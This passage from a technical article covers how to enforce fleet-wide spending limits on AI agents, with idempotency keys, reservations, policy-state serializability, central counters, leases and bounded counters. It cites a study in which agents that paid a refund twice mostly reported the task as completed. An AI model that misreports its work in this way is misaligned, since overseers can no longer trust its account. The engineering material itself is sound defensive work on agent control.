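Networks lose messages, so an instance may request a $50 refund and receive no answer. If it tries again, the service may make a second reservation for a refund that the provider pays only once, so the count is $50 too high. Or the service may reuse the first reservation while the provider pays twice, so the fleet has spent $100 but the count is only $50. If both the reservation and the payment happen twice, the limit holds but the customer receives $100.

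The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. A service that supports these keys carries out at most one action for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. The same key should cover both the reservation and the payment, so that neither can happen twice.

Checking whether a refund went through before trying again does not guarantee that it happens exactly once, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Suppose a request times out. If the network lost it, the agent must send it again to complete its task, and does so within, say, *T* minutes. If the request is instead delayed and will take effect after more than *T* minutes, the agent sees exactly the same thing until then, so it still sends the request again and the refund happens twice. An agent that knew the longest possible delay could wait that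 long before checking, but few services publish that figure.

Li also ran 25,930 trials with nine models on simulated services that produced various faults. Leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the confirmation was lost but an immediate check could reveal what had happened. They duplicated the action in 56% of trials when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a duplicate is unlikely to show up in an agent's own account of its work.

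In these harder cases, idempotency keys helped much more than better models did. When every service accepted a key, the overall share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. An enforcement point can prevent both mistakes by attaching the key itself. When a program did this, the agents carried out every action exactly once in 99% of trials.

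*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. In a fleet, a retry by another instance, or one that falls into the next time period, gets a new key and can pay the customer again. Two separate refunds with the same contents in the same period share a key, so the customer receives only one of them. The shop would do better to form the key from the complaint number and the refund's number within that complaint. Two instances that handle the same complaint then produce the same key, and the provider pays once.

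### Crashes and unknown outcomes

If the refund service crashes just after it reserves $50, the money stays on hold although no refund will use it. If it crashes after the payment but before settlement, the $50 on hold belongs to a real refund. After a restart, the service can't tell from the reservation alone which case occurred, so before it contacts the provider, it has to record that an action is about to begin.

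Zhang's runtime for agents saves the reservation and a description of the intended action together. After a crash, it releases the reservation only if it can establish that the call to the provider never started. If the call may have started, the runtime treats the outcome as unknown, charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, and does not repeat the call. It never takes a timeout or a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened.

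Mavashev's sample code for reservations releases the reservation after any error, including a timeout, even though the provider may have charged for the call before the program stopped waiting. If the shop used this code during a burst of refunds, and its payment provider paid each one but responded too slowly, the code would release every reservation and the service would never reach its limit.

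Wang's protocol is stricter and releases a reservation only if signing the payment fails. Once a signed payment has left the program, the reservation stays, since the agent could still send the payment to the network. A developer might also make reservations expire after a set time so that crashed instances don't block the budget. Automatic expiry is safe if the action has not begun. Once it has begun, an expired reservation should, for the same reason, count as spent until someone establishes otherwise.

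This caution has little effect on the shop on an ordinary day, when the budget has room for 80 refunds with unknown outcomes before the service has to refuse anyone. During a long failure at the payment provider, unknown outcomes could fill the whole budget. The service can clear them by querying the provider for the outcome linked to each key, and Zhang's runtime does this if the provider offers a reliable way.

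### Approvals that go out of date

So far, one service has both checked the limit and paid the refund. Many organisations separate these jobs. A program called a policy engine receives a request, applies written rules and returns "allow" or "deny", and another program carries out the action. This lets people review and change the rules without touching the payment code, but it again leaves a gap between the check and the action.

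*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) uses the term "stale authorization" for acting on an approval after the facts that justified it have changed. In its example, a team may spend ten credits a day and has spent nine. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. The policy engine approves both because it checks each request against the nine credits already spent, so the team spends eleven.

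Ordinary conflict checks can miss this because one transfer changes Alice's account and the other changes Bob's. The transfers conflict only through the team's running total, which the rule reads and each transfer raises. The shop's refunds have the same problem, since refunds to two customers involve different orders and cards but count toward one daily limit. A human approval can also be out of date by the time it is given if other actions use up the budget while the person is deciding.

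Peng and Wu's condition for a correct system is policy-state serializability. The policy state is the set of facts that the rules may consult, such as the amount spent. A run with overlapping operations satisfies the condition if there is a one-at-a-time sequence of the same operations with the same effects and the same final state. If one operation finished before another began, it must also come first in the sequence. Each decision must be the one the rules would give at that point:

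*dᵢ* = *P*(request *i*, *Sᵢ*)

Here *Sᵢ* is the policy state just before operation *i*, and *P* applies the rules. If *dᵢ* is "allow", the operation takes effect and produces the next state, *Sᵢ*₊₁. If *dᵢ* is "deny", the state stays the same.

The two transfers fail this test in either order. Ten credits would already have been spent before the second transfer, so the rule would refuse it, and no valid sequence contains both. Policy-state serializability applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a system that refused everything would not satisfy it, even though it would never exceed a budget.

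Peng and Wu built a prototype, MasuGate, that enforces the condition. The database operator declares which parts of the policy state each rule reads and which parts each action reads or changes. For a transfer, one of these parts is the team's budget. MasuGate protects the relevant parts from the rule check until the action takes effect, while actions that depend on other budgets can proceed at the same time. The guarantee holds only if the declarations are complete and every change to the policy state goes through MasuGate. It cannot protect a total that an administrator's script updates directly.

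In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. The policy engine Cedar, which received the running total with each request, let through an average of 80.8 transfers over five runs. A plain check without coordination let through 79.4. Both exceeded the budget by about 30 transfers. If this test used 32 simultaneous clients, as the paper's other main performance tests did, that excess would be consistent with the limit set by work in flight, which allows at most 31 extra transfers.

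MasuGate allowed exactly 50, as did a single lock around everything and a database transaction that Peng and Wu wrote by hand for this one rule. So an organisation can get the count right without a new kind of system. The argument for MasuGate is that its rules are easier to change and it doesn't make unrelated actions wait for each other, as a single lock does. Making five rule changes in MasuGate meant changing four lines of trusted code and 18 lines of rules, compared with 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version.

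A second test simulated a purchasing process with limits on each user's daily costs, each team's budget and the stock of each item. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another system for controlling agents. Each run had 256 purchases, and the test directed half of the demand at popular teams and items that were close to their limits. The averages over five runs were:

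| System | Purchases completed | Valid | Based on stale approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

Microsoft's toolkit has a built-in cost guard that checks and charges a user's daily costs in one atomic step, and no user exceeded that limit in any run. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock before the purchase reached the database, and in every run one team and one item exceeded their limits. The cost guard protected only the user's daily costs, so an organisation with limits on refunds, emails and model costs needs a race-free check for each.

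Both tests were scripts without any language models, and Peng and Wu designed them to produce many conflicts. They also configured the competing products themselves, and note that the protection such products give depends on how a developer connects them to the database. The results are good evidence that approving an action and carrying it out later can break a shared limit, but they don't measure how often this would happen to customers of either product.

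In the prototype, the counts and the actions were in the same database, which could save both or neither. The shop's payments happen at another company, so its database transactions can't include them. For such cases, Peng and Wu recommend reserving the amount first, recording the intended action, calling the outside service with an idempotency key, and then settling or releasing the reservation depending on the outcome. They have not yet built this part. Under this design, the shop's database transaction should cover only the reservation, and the $50 should stay on hold until the payment provider confirms the outcome.

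## What a central counter costs in time and throughput

If every refund has to reserve its $50 from one shared count, each refund waits while a message travels to the counter and back, and the counter can handle only a limited number of reservations a second. The delay and the loss of throughput are both small for 200 instances in one region. They grow with the size of the fleet, the number of items in each action and the distance between the places that share the count.

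### The path of one check

Suppose an instance calls the refund tool. The call goes to a gateway, which identifies the caller, the budget to charge and the amount. The gateway then requests approval from a counting service, which updates a number in a data store. Jausovec demonstrates such a chain in *Agentgateway rate limiting for agents*, using two gateways, a counting service and Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

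*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a PayPal benchmark of the delay that a gateway adds. Two gateway instances, each with four virtual processors, passed about 2,250 requests a second to a synthetic model service with a fixed delay of 110 milliseconds (ms). The gateway added a median of 4 ms. At the 99th percentile, which only one request in a hundred exceeds, it added 11 ms. Both figures were the same at half the load, and no request failed.

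A full budget check would probably take longer. PayPal lists the benchmarked steps as identifying the caller, choosing the model, fetching the vendor's credential and rewriting the request, and doesn't mention a budget check. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could identify them from memory. The measurement also ended when the model service began to respond, so it excluded the recording of spending, which PayPal's gateway does only after the response.

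Applying the organisation's rules need not add much time to each call. TokenOps, Microsoft's spending control for agents, prepares its decisions in the background, so before each call it only has to read a count and make a comparison.

The store adds the next delay. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) explains that Redis can run the whole check as one short script, and that no other script can run until it finishes. Checking and reserving then take a single trip. But Redis normally confirms an update before copying it to a second machine. If the first machine crashes in between, the second takes over with a count that is too low. During the shop's burst, each second of lost updates would let the fleet pay out another $1,000. Guan accepts such losses for rate limits because refusing all traffic would be worse, but they are harder to accept for a limit on refunds because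 the money is gone.

A store can close this gap by copying each update before it replies. Amazon's Redis-compatible MemoryDB does this by saving every update in a journal that spans several data centres in one region. Guyader and McGehee's *Measuring database performance of Amazon MemoryDB for Redis* reports median delays of 0.3–0.6 ms for reads and 3.4–4.5 ms for writes, with 100 connections from machines near the main copy.

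If the count must survive the loss of a whole region, each update has to travel much further. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, put the delay for committing an update between Virginia and Oregon at 83 ms.

| Part of the check | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Gateway | 4 ms (median), 11 ms (99th percentile) |
| Rules prepared in advance | negligible |
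| Reservation copied to other data centres in the region | 3.4–4.5 ms |
| Reservation copied from Virginia to Oregon instead | about 83 ms |

These figures come from different systems, so their sum is only a rough guide. The shop could plan for about 10 ms per check within a region and 90 ms across the United States. Within a region, the shared count accounts for less than half of the delay, and the shop needs a gateway anyway. The later settlement needn't delay the agent, because the reservation already covers the refund.

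### How long each update holds the budget

If each update to the budget prevents the next from starting for *t* seconds, throughput is at most 1/*t* updates a second. Bailis and colleagues state this upper bound for conflicting database transactions that run one at a time.

Suppose the shop locked its budget while the payment provider processed each refund, and this took one second. The fleet could then issue only one refund a second, however fast its computers were, but the burst requires 20. With reservations, the service locks the budget only while it updates the count. If that takes 10 ms, the service can make at most 100 updates a second. The burst requires 40, because each refund needs one update to reserve the money and another to settle it.

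Queues form well before the ceiling. If updates arrive at random at a rate of *λ* a second, and each holds the budget for exactly *t* seconds, the average wait is

*W* = *λt*² / (2(1 − *λt*)).

When *t* is 10 ms, the shop's 40 updates a second wait 3.3 ms on average. At 90 updates a second the average wait is 45 ms, and at 99 it is about half a second. Updates that arrive together wait longer than this formula predicts. If all 200 instances made a request at the same moment, the last would wait about two seconds.

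A store can complete many writes a second even if each one takes several milliseconds. In the MemoryDB test, with 100 connections to one size of machine, the median write took 3.5 ms and the store completed 28,499 writes a second. If it had handled one write at a time, at 3.5 ms each, it would have completed at most 286 a second. With 200 connections, throughput rose to 52,216 writes a second, while the median time rose to 3.7 ms. The store was evidently working on new writes while earlier ones were on their way to the journal.

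This overlap is safe for a budget if one machine, the leader, makes all the decisions. The leader counts the first reservation before it checks the second, and it sends both to the journal in that order. It sends each reply only after the journal has saved the reservation, so no refund can begin based on a reservation that a crash might erase.

The system must also prevent two machines from acting as leader at once, because each could give out the last of the budget. Brooker (2024) points out in *MemoryDB* that a time-limited leadership lease is not enough, because a machine can check its lease, pause, and write after the lease has run out. The journal can prevent this by rejecting any write that doesn't come from the current leader. The leader can then send new writes without waiting for earlier ones to finish.

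The MemoryDB test spread its writes over three million keys, so it did not directly measure how fast one counter can be updated. Redis processes commands one at a time regardless of which key they change, which suggests one counter could handle a similar rate.

### Why more servers do not help

PayPal can add gateways when traffic grows because each gateway handles its requests independently. Adding servers that must all agree on one count reduces throughput instead. Bailis and colleagues calculated the highest possible throughput when every server has to confirm an update before the next can begin. Within one data centre, the maximum was 1,125 updates a second for two servers and 173 for eight, because a larger group is more likely to include a slow reply.

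Databases usually scale by sharding, which places different keys on different servers. This works well for many small limits. If each of the shop's 200 instances had its own budget, ten servers could keep 20 counters each, and a busy counter on one server wouldn't delay the others. A fleet-wide limit has one counter, which sits on one server, so the other nine can't share its load. In Amazon's DynamoDB database, each partition of a table accepts at most 1,000 small writes a second, according to AWS's *Best practices for designing and using partition keys effectively in DynamoDB*. A counter stored as one item can't exceed that rate, however large the table is.

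Peng and Wu measured the benefit of locking each budget separately in tests of MasuGate, their system for keeping approvals valid until an action takes effect. In each run, 32 clients made 512 transfers charged to 16 budgets. One version used a single global lock for all the budgets, and another locked only the budget that a transfer used. Peng and Wu also added up to 10 ms of work to each transfer while it held the lock.

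| Version | Transfers a second, no added work | Transfers a second, 10 ms of added work |
|---|---|---|
| One global lock | about 102 | 52.7 |
| MasuGate, one lock per budget | 88.9 | 86.4 |

The global lock follows the 1/*t* rule closely. At 102 transfers a second, each takes 9.8 ms. Adding 10 ms of work to each transfer should reduce the rate to about 51 a second, and Peng and Wu measured 52.7. With separate locks, transfers on different budgets could do the added work at the same time, so the rate hardly fell. Without the added work, the global lock was faster because MasuGate's extra bookkeeping took more time than running transfers in parallel saved.

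The 64% advantage of separate locks at 10 ms depends on having 16 budgets. If every action counted toward one fleet-wide limit, all actions would need the same lock, and MasuGate would have to process them one at a time, like the global lock. A version of MasuGate that reserved amounts first, as the shop does, was only 21% faster than the global lock at 10 ms. The absolute rates are low partly because the prototype was written in Python, had its own database and audit records, and ran on a single computer with a laptop processor.

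The shop could split its count into ten parts on ten servers, but a strict check would have to read all ten, which requires coordination again. Giving each part its own $1,000 limit would avoid this but, like any equal split, would cause false refusals.

Batching raises the counter's maximum throughput without splitting the budget. If 50 reservations are waiting, the counter can approve as many as fit within the limit and record them in one update. If each update takes 10 ms, batches of 50 raise the maximum from 100 reservations a second to 5,000 while still enforcing the limit exactly. Each reservation may wait slightly longer for its batch to start.

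### How fast agents act

People expect a web page to respond in a fraction of a second, so a 10 ms check can matter. Agents spend far longer than that waiting for models. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. On average, a user's request took 4.3 minutes and led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. A 10 ms check on each of these calls would add about 0.2 seconds, or less than 0.1% of the request's duration. Even a 90 ms check would add only 1.8 seconds, or 0.7%.

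Average tool times can hide how much a check slows quick calls. Tool calls in these sessions took from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that lasted over a minute accounted for 85% of the total tool time. A strict check could double the time it takes to read a small file, but the agent then has to wait for the model again. With Codex, the first piece of the reply took about 3.1 seconds to arrive, and a typical 214-token reply took roughly another 3.5 seconds to write. Even if models became ten times faster, a 10 ms check would add less than 2% to each model call.

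Traces from Microsoft's business software show a similar pace. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports median gaps of 6–10 seconds between consecutive steps in a session for three agent products and a chat product. Some of these gaps include time a person spent reading or typing, so an agent working alone may act faster. The shop's burst of one refund per instance every ten seconds is close to this range.

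### A strict read or a local copy

TokenOps can apply a budget to a single run of a task, a type of agent or a group of users. It offers a strict check and a faster, looser one. The strict check reads the shared count before every model call, which takes one trip over the network. The looser check, which is the default, reads a local copy instead and reports the actual spending to the shared store just after the call.

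An early version of TokenOps kept a separate count in each process, so two agents with a joint budget of $2 could spend $4. The software still passed every test. The developers then moved the count to a shared ledger. The default mode also uses this ledger, but its local copies can be out of date when a call begins.

This default would be a poor choice for the shop. Suppose each of the 200 instances has its own copy, refreshes it only after its own refunds, and takes its turn in the burst. The first round of refunds uses up the whole $10,000, but every copy except the last one refreshed still shows room for another refund. The fleet therefore issues 199 more and pays out $19,950, which exceeds the limit by $9,950 and saves only a few milliseconds per refund.

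Model calls are different because one call usually costs cents, so the overshoot is small. According to Guan, Databricks also accepted temporary overshoot in exchange for much shorter delays.

A strict read alone doesn't prevent the check-then-act race, so the check also has to reserve the money. The combined operation still takes one round trip, but it is a write, and in MemoryDB a write takes several milliseconds longer than a read. An exact refund limit is worth that delay when the agent's next step takes seconds.

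### Where one counter is too slow

A fleet can overload a central counter even if each agent acts slowly. If *N* instances each act every *g* seconds, and each action needs two updates, the counter has to handle 2*N*/*g* updates a second. The table applies this formula to the ceilings above, with one action per instance every ten seconds and no batching.

| Counter | Updates a second, at most | Largest fleet |
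|---|---|---|
| MemoryDB, lowest write rate measured | about 22,000 | 110,000 instances |
| One DynamoDB item | 1,000 | 5,000 instances |
| Peng and Wu's global lock, no added work | about 102 | 510 instances |
| Budget locked during a commit from Virginia to Oregon | 12 | 60 instances |

The MemoryDB figure assumes that one key performs as well as many. It is a measured rate, so the true limit may be higher. Any of the first three counters can easily handle the shop's 200 instances. At a much larger scale, Arya and colleagues recorded 104 million model calls in 24 hours from Microsoft's business chat product, an average of about 1,200 a second. Reserving and settling each call would take about 2,400 updates a second, more than twice what one DynamoDB item accepts but well within MemoryDB's measured rate. Peak traffic would be higher than the average, so an organisation of this size would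 need an in-memory counter, batching or both.

Far fewer agents can overload a counter if they read records in bulk. If 200 instances each read 1,000 customer records a second and update the counter separately for each one, the counter has to process 200,000 updates a second. A single instance would also be slow, since a million 4 ms checks made one after another take over an hour.

Reserving records in batches of 10,000 solves this, because the same million records then need only 100 checks, which take 0.4 seconds. But a query that returns 200 records still keeps 10,000 reserved until it settles, and near the limit other instances may be wrongly refused. A limit on distinct records also needs a comparison for every identifier. If each comparison takes a microsecond, a batch of 10,000 holds the budget for 10 ms.

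Distance causes the sharpest drop in throughput. Under the commit method that Bailis and colleagues studied, throughput peaked at 12 updates a second between Virginia and Oregon, and at just over two among eight locations on several continents. The shop might tolerate 12, since it has only 120 refunds on an ordinary day and processing a burst more slowly would do no harm. A fleet that takes 20 legitimate actions a second could not keep up at either rate.

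DynamoDB can keep a table in several regions, but in its default mode a counter can undercount. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* explains that each region checks conditions against its own copy, and that when two regions change an item at the same time, the later change replaces the other. Suppose the count is $5,000 and two regions each add $50 at once. Both write $5,050, so once the copies agree, the count is $5,050 even though the fleet has paid out $5,100.

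The strongly consistent mode avoids this by copying each write to at least one other region before confirming it. According to AWS's *Using DynamoDB global tables*, the extra delay grows with the round-trip time to the nearest participating region. If two regions try to change the counter at once, one write fails and must be retried, which could happen often when every action changes the same item. The tables must also stay within one group of regions (United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific), so this mode can't keep one count for a fleet that works in both Virginia and Frankfurt.

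Such a fleet can instead keep its counter in one home region. If the round trip from Frankfurt to Virginia takes 100 ms, each refund from Frankfurt waits that much longer, which is short compared with a model call of several seconds. The counter can handle other requests while the message crosses the Atlantic, so its maximum throughput stays high. But no instance in Frankfurt can make a strict check when the link to Virginia is down.

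## Dividing the budget in advance

The shop's gateway in Frankfurt could receive part of the budget each morning, called a budget lease, instead of sending every refund to Virginia for approval. With $2,000 of the day's $10,000, it can approve 40 refunds by checking its own balance, without sending a message across the Atlantic. The fleet can't exceed its limit as long as the leases never add up to more than the budget. But any leased money that Frankfurt doesn't use is stranded, and Virginia may have to refuse a customer's refund because of it.

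### Why local checks are enough

At any moment, every dollar of the limit *L* is in one of three places. The fleet has spent it, it sits unspent in somebody's lease, or it is still in a central pool. If *S* is the amount spent, *B*₁ to *B*ₙ are the unspent balances of *n* leases, and *P* is the pool, then

*S* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₙ + *P* = *L*.

A grant moves money from *P* to one of the balances, an approved refund moves it from a balance to *S*, and a return moves it from a balance back to *P*. Each step adds to one term what it takes from another, so the sum stays at *L*. No term can fall below zero, so spending plus outstanding leases is at most *L*, and so is spending alone.

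Only grants and returns change the pool, so only they need the shared ledger. A gateway that spends $50 lowers its own balance, which no other gateway can use, so it doesn't need to know what the rest of the fleet has spent. It still has to check and reduce that balance in one indivisible step to prevent a check-then-act race among its own refunds.

The argument also requires that dividing a budget moves money without copying it. Ye and Tan's rule that subagents' budgets may not add up to more than their parent's divides a budget this way. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that tasks can also merge again. If two subagents refer to the same $100 and both pass their work to a third agent, which adds up the two allowances, the third agent has $200 to spend although only $100 exists. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore gives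 each unit of budget exactly one owner. A model can propose an action, but it can't create, settle or refund budget.

### Escrow and movable limits

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) dealt with records that many users change at once, such as the stock of a popular item. Locking the record until an order is complete makes other users wait. O'Neil's method sets aside the quantity an order may need and leaves the rest available. The database tests each request against the lowest level the stock could reach. Suppose there are 100 units in stock and one order sets aside 50. If a second order asks for 50 on condition that at least 20 remain, the database rejects it, because nothing would remain if both orders went through.

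The reservations in the shop's refund service follow the same rule, since they count money on hold as spent. O'Neil also let a transaction set aside more than it initially needed, and compared this to an advance on travel expenses. This is similar to a lease, but each quantity was still stored in a single database.

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) divides one limit among several computers. Each computer works freely within its own limit, and the computers can adjust their limits later. The computer giving up budget must lower its limit before the other raises its own.

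Suppose Virginia has a limit of $6,000 and has paid out $5,500, while Frankfurt has a limit of $4,000 and has paid out $1,500. Splitting the remaining $3,000 equally means raising Virginia's limit to $7,000 and lowering Frankfurt's to $3,000. Frankfurt lowers its limit first and then sends a message, and Virginia raises its limit when the message arrives. While the message is travelling, the two limits add up to $9,000, which is below the fleet's $10,000 limit. If Virginia went first, they would add up to $11,000 for a while, and the fleet could overshoot by $1,000.

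If the network loses the message, $1,000 is stranded but the limit still holds. The protocol's proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about delivery, and messages can arrive in any order because each one carries a change, such as "add $1,000", rather than a new limit. But a duplicate message would be dangerous, because Virginia would add $1,000 twice. Each transfer therefore needs a unique number that lets the receiver recognise duplicates, like the idempotency key on a refund.

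The protocol does not specify when a site should request more of the budget or how much it should get. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest that a site request more when it nears its limit, and that what is left then be split. They also suggest that a site wait between attempts once its requests start to fail. Otherwise, when the whole budget is gone, the sites keep sending each other requests that none can fill.

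They calculated the protocol's performance for two sites and compared it with two-phase commit, in which both sites lock their data and agree on every transaction. When no limits had to move, throughput was 25% higher for heavy transactions and 83% higher for light ones. When every transaction hit its limit and had to wait for a change, light transactions still took 228 ms instead of 340 ms, and heavy ones 462 ms instead of 556 ms. These estimates assume early-1990s computers, and the second comparison also assumes that the other site always has budget to spare.

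### The bounded counter

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, built a version for data centres that exchange updates in the background. They call it a bounded counter. Each site keeps a copy of a table that records the budget each site started with, every transfer between sites and what each site has spent. With a third site in Singapore, the shop's table might look like this:

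| Site | Initial budget | Given to Frankfurt | Given to Singapore | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Frankfurt | $0 | – | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Singapore | $0 | $0 | – | $500 | $2,500 |

The last column follows from the others. If *R*ᵢᵢ is site *i*'s initial budget, *R*ᵢⱼ is the total it has given to site *j*, and *U*ᵢ is what it has spent, then its balance is

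*B*ᵢ = *R*ᵢᵢ + Σ *R*ⱼᵢ − Σ *R*ᵢⱼ − *U*ᵢ,

where both sums run over all the other sites *j*.

Only Frankfurt changes the Frankfurt row, so Frankfurt's copy always includes everything it has spent or given away. The copy may lack a recent transfer from another site, in which case it shows less budget than Frankfurt has. An out-of-date copy can therefore cause a false refusal but never an overshoot. The stored numbers only go up, so two sites can merge their copies by keeping the larger value of each entry, and an update that arrives twice changes nothing.

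A site that runs low sends a background request to a site with more units for half the difference between their balances. No site gives away more than half its balance in response to such a request. Balegas and colleagues tested this with data centres in the eastern US, the western US and Europe, where round trips took 80–163 ms. Five clients used up a counter of 6,000 units. Most operations were fast, but a few had to wait for a transfer, and these waits became more frequent as the units ran out. Once all the units were gone, each site refused further operations without contacting the others.

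For comparison, the team had clients read an ordinary replicated counter and subtract from it if the value was positive. This counter exceeded the limit, and by more when there were more clients, while the bounded counter never exceeded it. *Stingray* (2025) applies bounded counters to payments from a cryptocurrency account, so the payments don't need the consensus step that blockchains normally use to order transactions.

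### The life of a lease

A single organisation can usually keep a central ledger of its leases, which is simpler than having the sites trade with each other. Phone companies have a standard for this, RFC 8506, which Bertz et al. (2019) set out in *Diameter Credit-Control Application*. A server reserves money from a prepaid customer's account and grants the network a number of units, such as megabytes. The network delivers the service, reports the units used and asks for more. A fleet of agents can use much the same cycle:

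1. **Request.** A gateway asks the ledger for an amount *q*. It attaches a unique lease number, so that repeating the request can't produce two leases.
2. **Grant.** In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that reported spending, outstanding leases and *q* together stay within *L*. It saves the lease before it replies.
3. **Spend.** The gateway deducts each refund from its balance before it contacts the payment provider.
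4. **Renew.** Before the money or the time runs out, the gateway reports its spending and asks for more.
5. **Return.** A gateway that no longer needs the lease stops using it and reports what it has spent, including any refund whose outcome is unknown. The ledger puts the rest back into the pool.
6. **Expire.** When the time is up, the gateway stops and reports as in step 5. If no report arrives, the ledger keeps the unreported amount out of the pool.

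Under RFC 8506, a client that has reported its use holds no units until the next grant arrives. Bertz et al. therefore leave it to the client to request more well before a grant runs out. If Frankfurt waits until its balance is zero, its next customer must wait for a round trip to Virginia, the delay the lease was meant to avoid.

The standard also deals with "credit fragmentation", in which many small reservations tie up one account, by letting services with different prices draw on one pool. Each service has a multiplier that converts its units into the pool's. In the standard's example, a service at $1 per megabyte uses up the pool twice as fast as one at $0.50. If the shop's limit also covered goodwill vouchers, a gateway should hold one lease for both refunds and vouchers. With two leases, it could run out of refund money while voucher money went unused.

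If a price rise is due, Bertz et al. recommend granting only as many units as the customer could afford at the higher price. Similarly, if a lease is measured in model tokens but the limit is in dollars, and the agents can switch to a more expensive model, the ledger has to calculate the lease size using that model's price.

### Late clocks and crashed holders

Expiry lets the ledger recover money from a gateway that has stopped responding, but it is unsafe if the gateway's clock is slow. After ten minutes, say, the ledger treats the gateway as stopped and leases its money to another, while the first gateway may still be issuing refunds.

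A safety margin can cover this error. The gateway should measure elapsed time, starting when it sends its request, and stop after *D* seconds. The ledger starts its own timer when it grants the lease, which is slightly later. If either clock can run fast or slow by a fraction *ε*, the gateway's *D* seconds may last as long as *D*/(1 − *ε*), while a wait of *W* seconds at the ledger may be as short as *W*/(1 + *ε*). The ledger is safe if

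*W* ≥ *D*(1 + *ε*)/(1 − *ε*), which is roughly *D*(1 + 2*ε*).

For a ten-minute lease and clocks that are accurate to one part in a thousand, the margin is only 1.2 seconds.

A margin doesn't help if the program checks its lease, freezes for a minute and then sends the refund. Brooker describes this problem for leadership leases. A margin also doesn't recall a refund already on its way. Zhu and Wang show the consequences with a budget of two paid actions, divided equally between workers A and B. B uses its share. A sends a payment, but the reply gets lost, so the controller gives up on A and returns A's share to the common budget. B spends this share too, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although every division of the budget was correct.

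For refunds, expiry should therefore stop the holder from spending the money but not release it. The ledger should put money back in the pool only when the holder reports it as unspent, or when other evidence shows that no refund used it. A slow clock then can't cause an overshoot, because nobody else can use the money until the holder has given it up. Expiry still makes holders report regularly and return what they don't need.

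This rule can strand unspent money when a holder crashes. Suppose an instance has a $200 lease, reports one $50 refund and then crashes. It may have spent none of the other $150, or all of it. If the ledger releases the $150 and the instance had already spent it, the fleet can exceed its limit by $150, or by $1,500 after ten such crashes. The ledger must therefore count the money as spent, even though ten crashes may then strand $1,500 that nobody used. Smaller leases reduce the uncertain amount, but more frequent reports don't, because the instance could have spent the rest of its lease just after its last report.

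The shop can recover some of this money later from the holder's saved records or the payment provider, as it would after a crash with a single reservation. Zhu and Wang's ledger has a separate category for uncertain amounts, which it calls quarantined:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

An amount leaves quarantine only when there is trustworthy evidence of what happened, or when the organisation permanently forfeits it. Zhu and Wang exhaustively checked small models of the protocol and deliberately crashed a two-process prototype, and spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried. They haven't run the protocol with real agents or in production.

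Balegas and colleagues note that if a data centre fails permanently, the other sites can recover its share, since their copies of the table show what it owned. This needs the same caution, because those copies may not include the failed site's last few payments.

Leases should also expire by the end of the budget period they belong to, whenever they began. If gateways hold $10,000 in unspent leases at midnight and can still use them the next morning, the fleet could pay out $20,000 in one day by spending both those leases and the new day's $10,000 budget.

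### What leases cost the shop

Suppose each of the 200 instances takes a $200 lease when its first refund request arrives and keeps it all day. Fifty leases use up the whole $10,000. If each of the 50 holders has issued one refund, the fleet has paid out only $2,500. The remaining $7,500 is stranded in those leases, and the other 150 instances have to refuse every customer.

This would happen on an ordinary day. If the 120 refund requests reach instances at random, the fiftieth lease is issued after about 57 of them. About 47 of the remaining requests then reach instances without a lease. The table shows the same calculation for other lease sizes, again assuming that no instance returns a lease.

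| Size of lease | Leases in the budget | Lowest spending at which another instance gets nothing | Refunds refused on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 200 | $10,000 | none |
| $100 | 100 | $5,000 | fewer than 1 of 120 |
| $200 | 50 | $2,500 | about 47 of 120 |
| $500 | 20 | $1,000 | about 89 of 120 |

The equal split, the simplest scheme, needs no communication and refuses only about 30 refunds. Leases of $200 do worse because the first instances to ask take money that others need. Leases of $100 work but save very little communication, since an ordinary day needs about 95 of them, compared with 120 separate reservations at a central counter. Most instances issue at most one refund a day, so they rarely use the rest of a lease.

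Leasing to gateways works much better, because each gateway serves many instances. Suppose two gateways draw leases of $1,000, request a new one only when the old one is empty, and take whatever is left when the pool can't cover a full lease. An ordinary day then requires six or seven grants instead of 120 reservations. When one gateway requests a lease from an empty pool, the other holds at most $950, because it has already issued at least one refund from its current lease. A false refusal therefore can't happen until the fleet has paid out $9,050.

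With *n* holders, leases of size *q* and actions of size *a*, the budget stranded at the moment of a refusal is at most (*n* − 1)(*q* − *a*). To avoid false refusals on a day when customers are due a total of *D*, it is enough to choose

*q* ≤ *a* + (*L* − *D*)/(*n* − 1).

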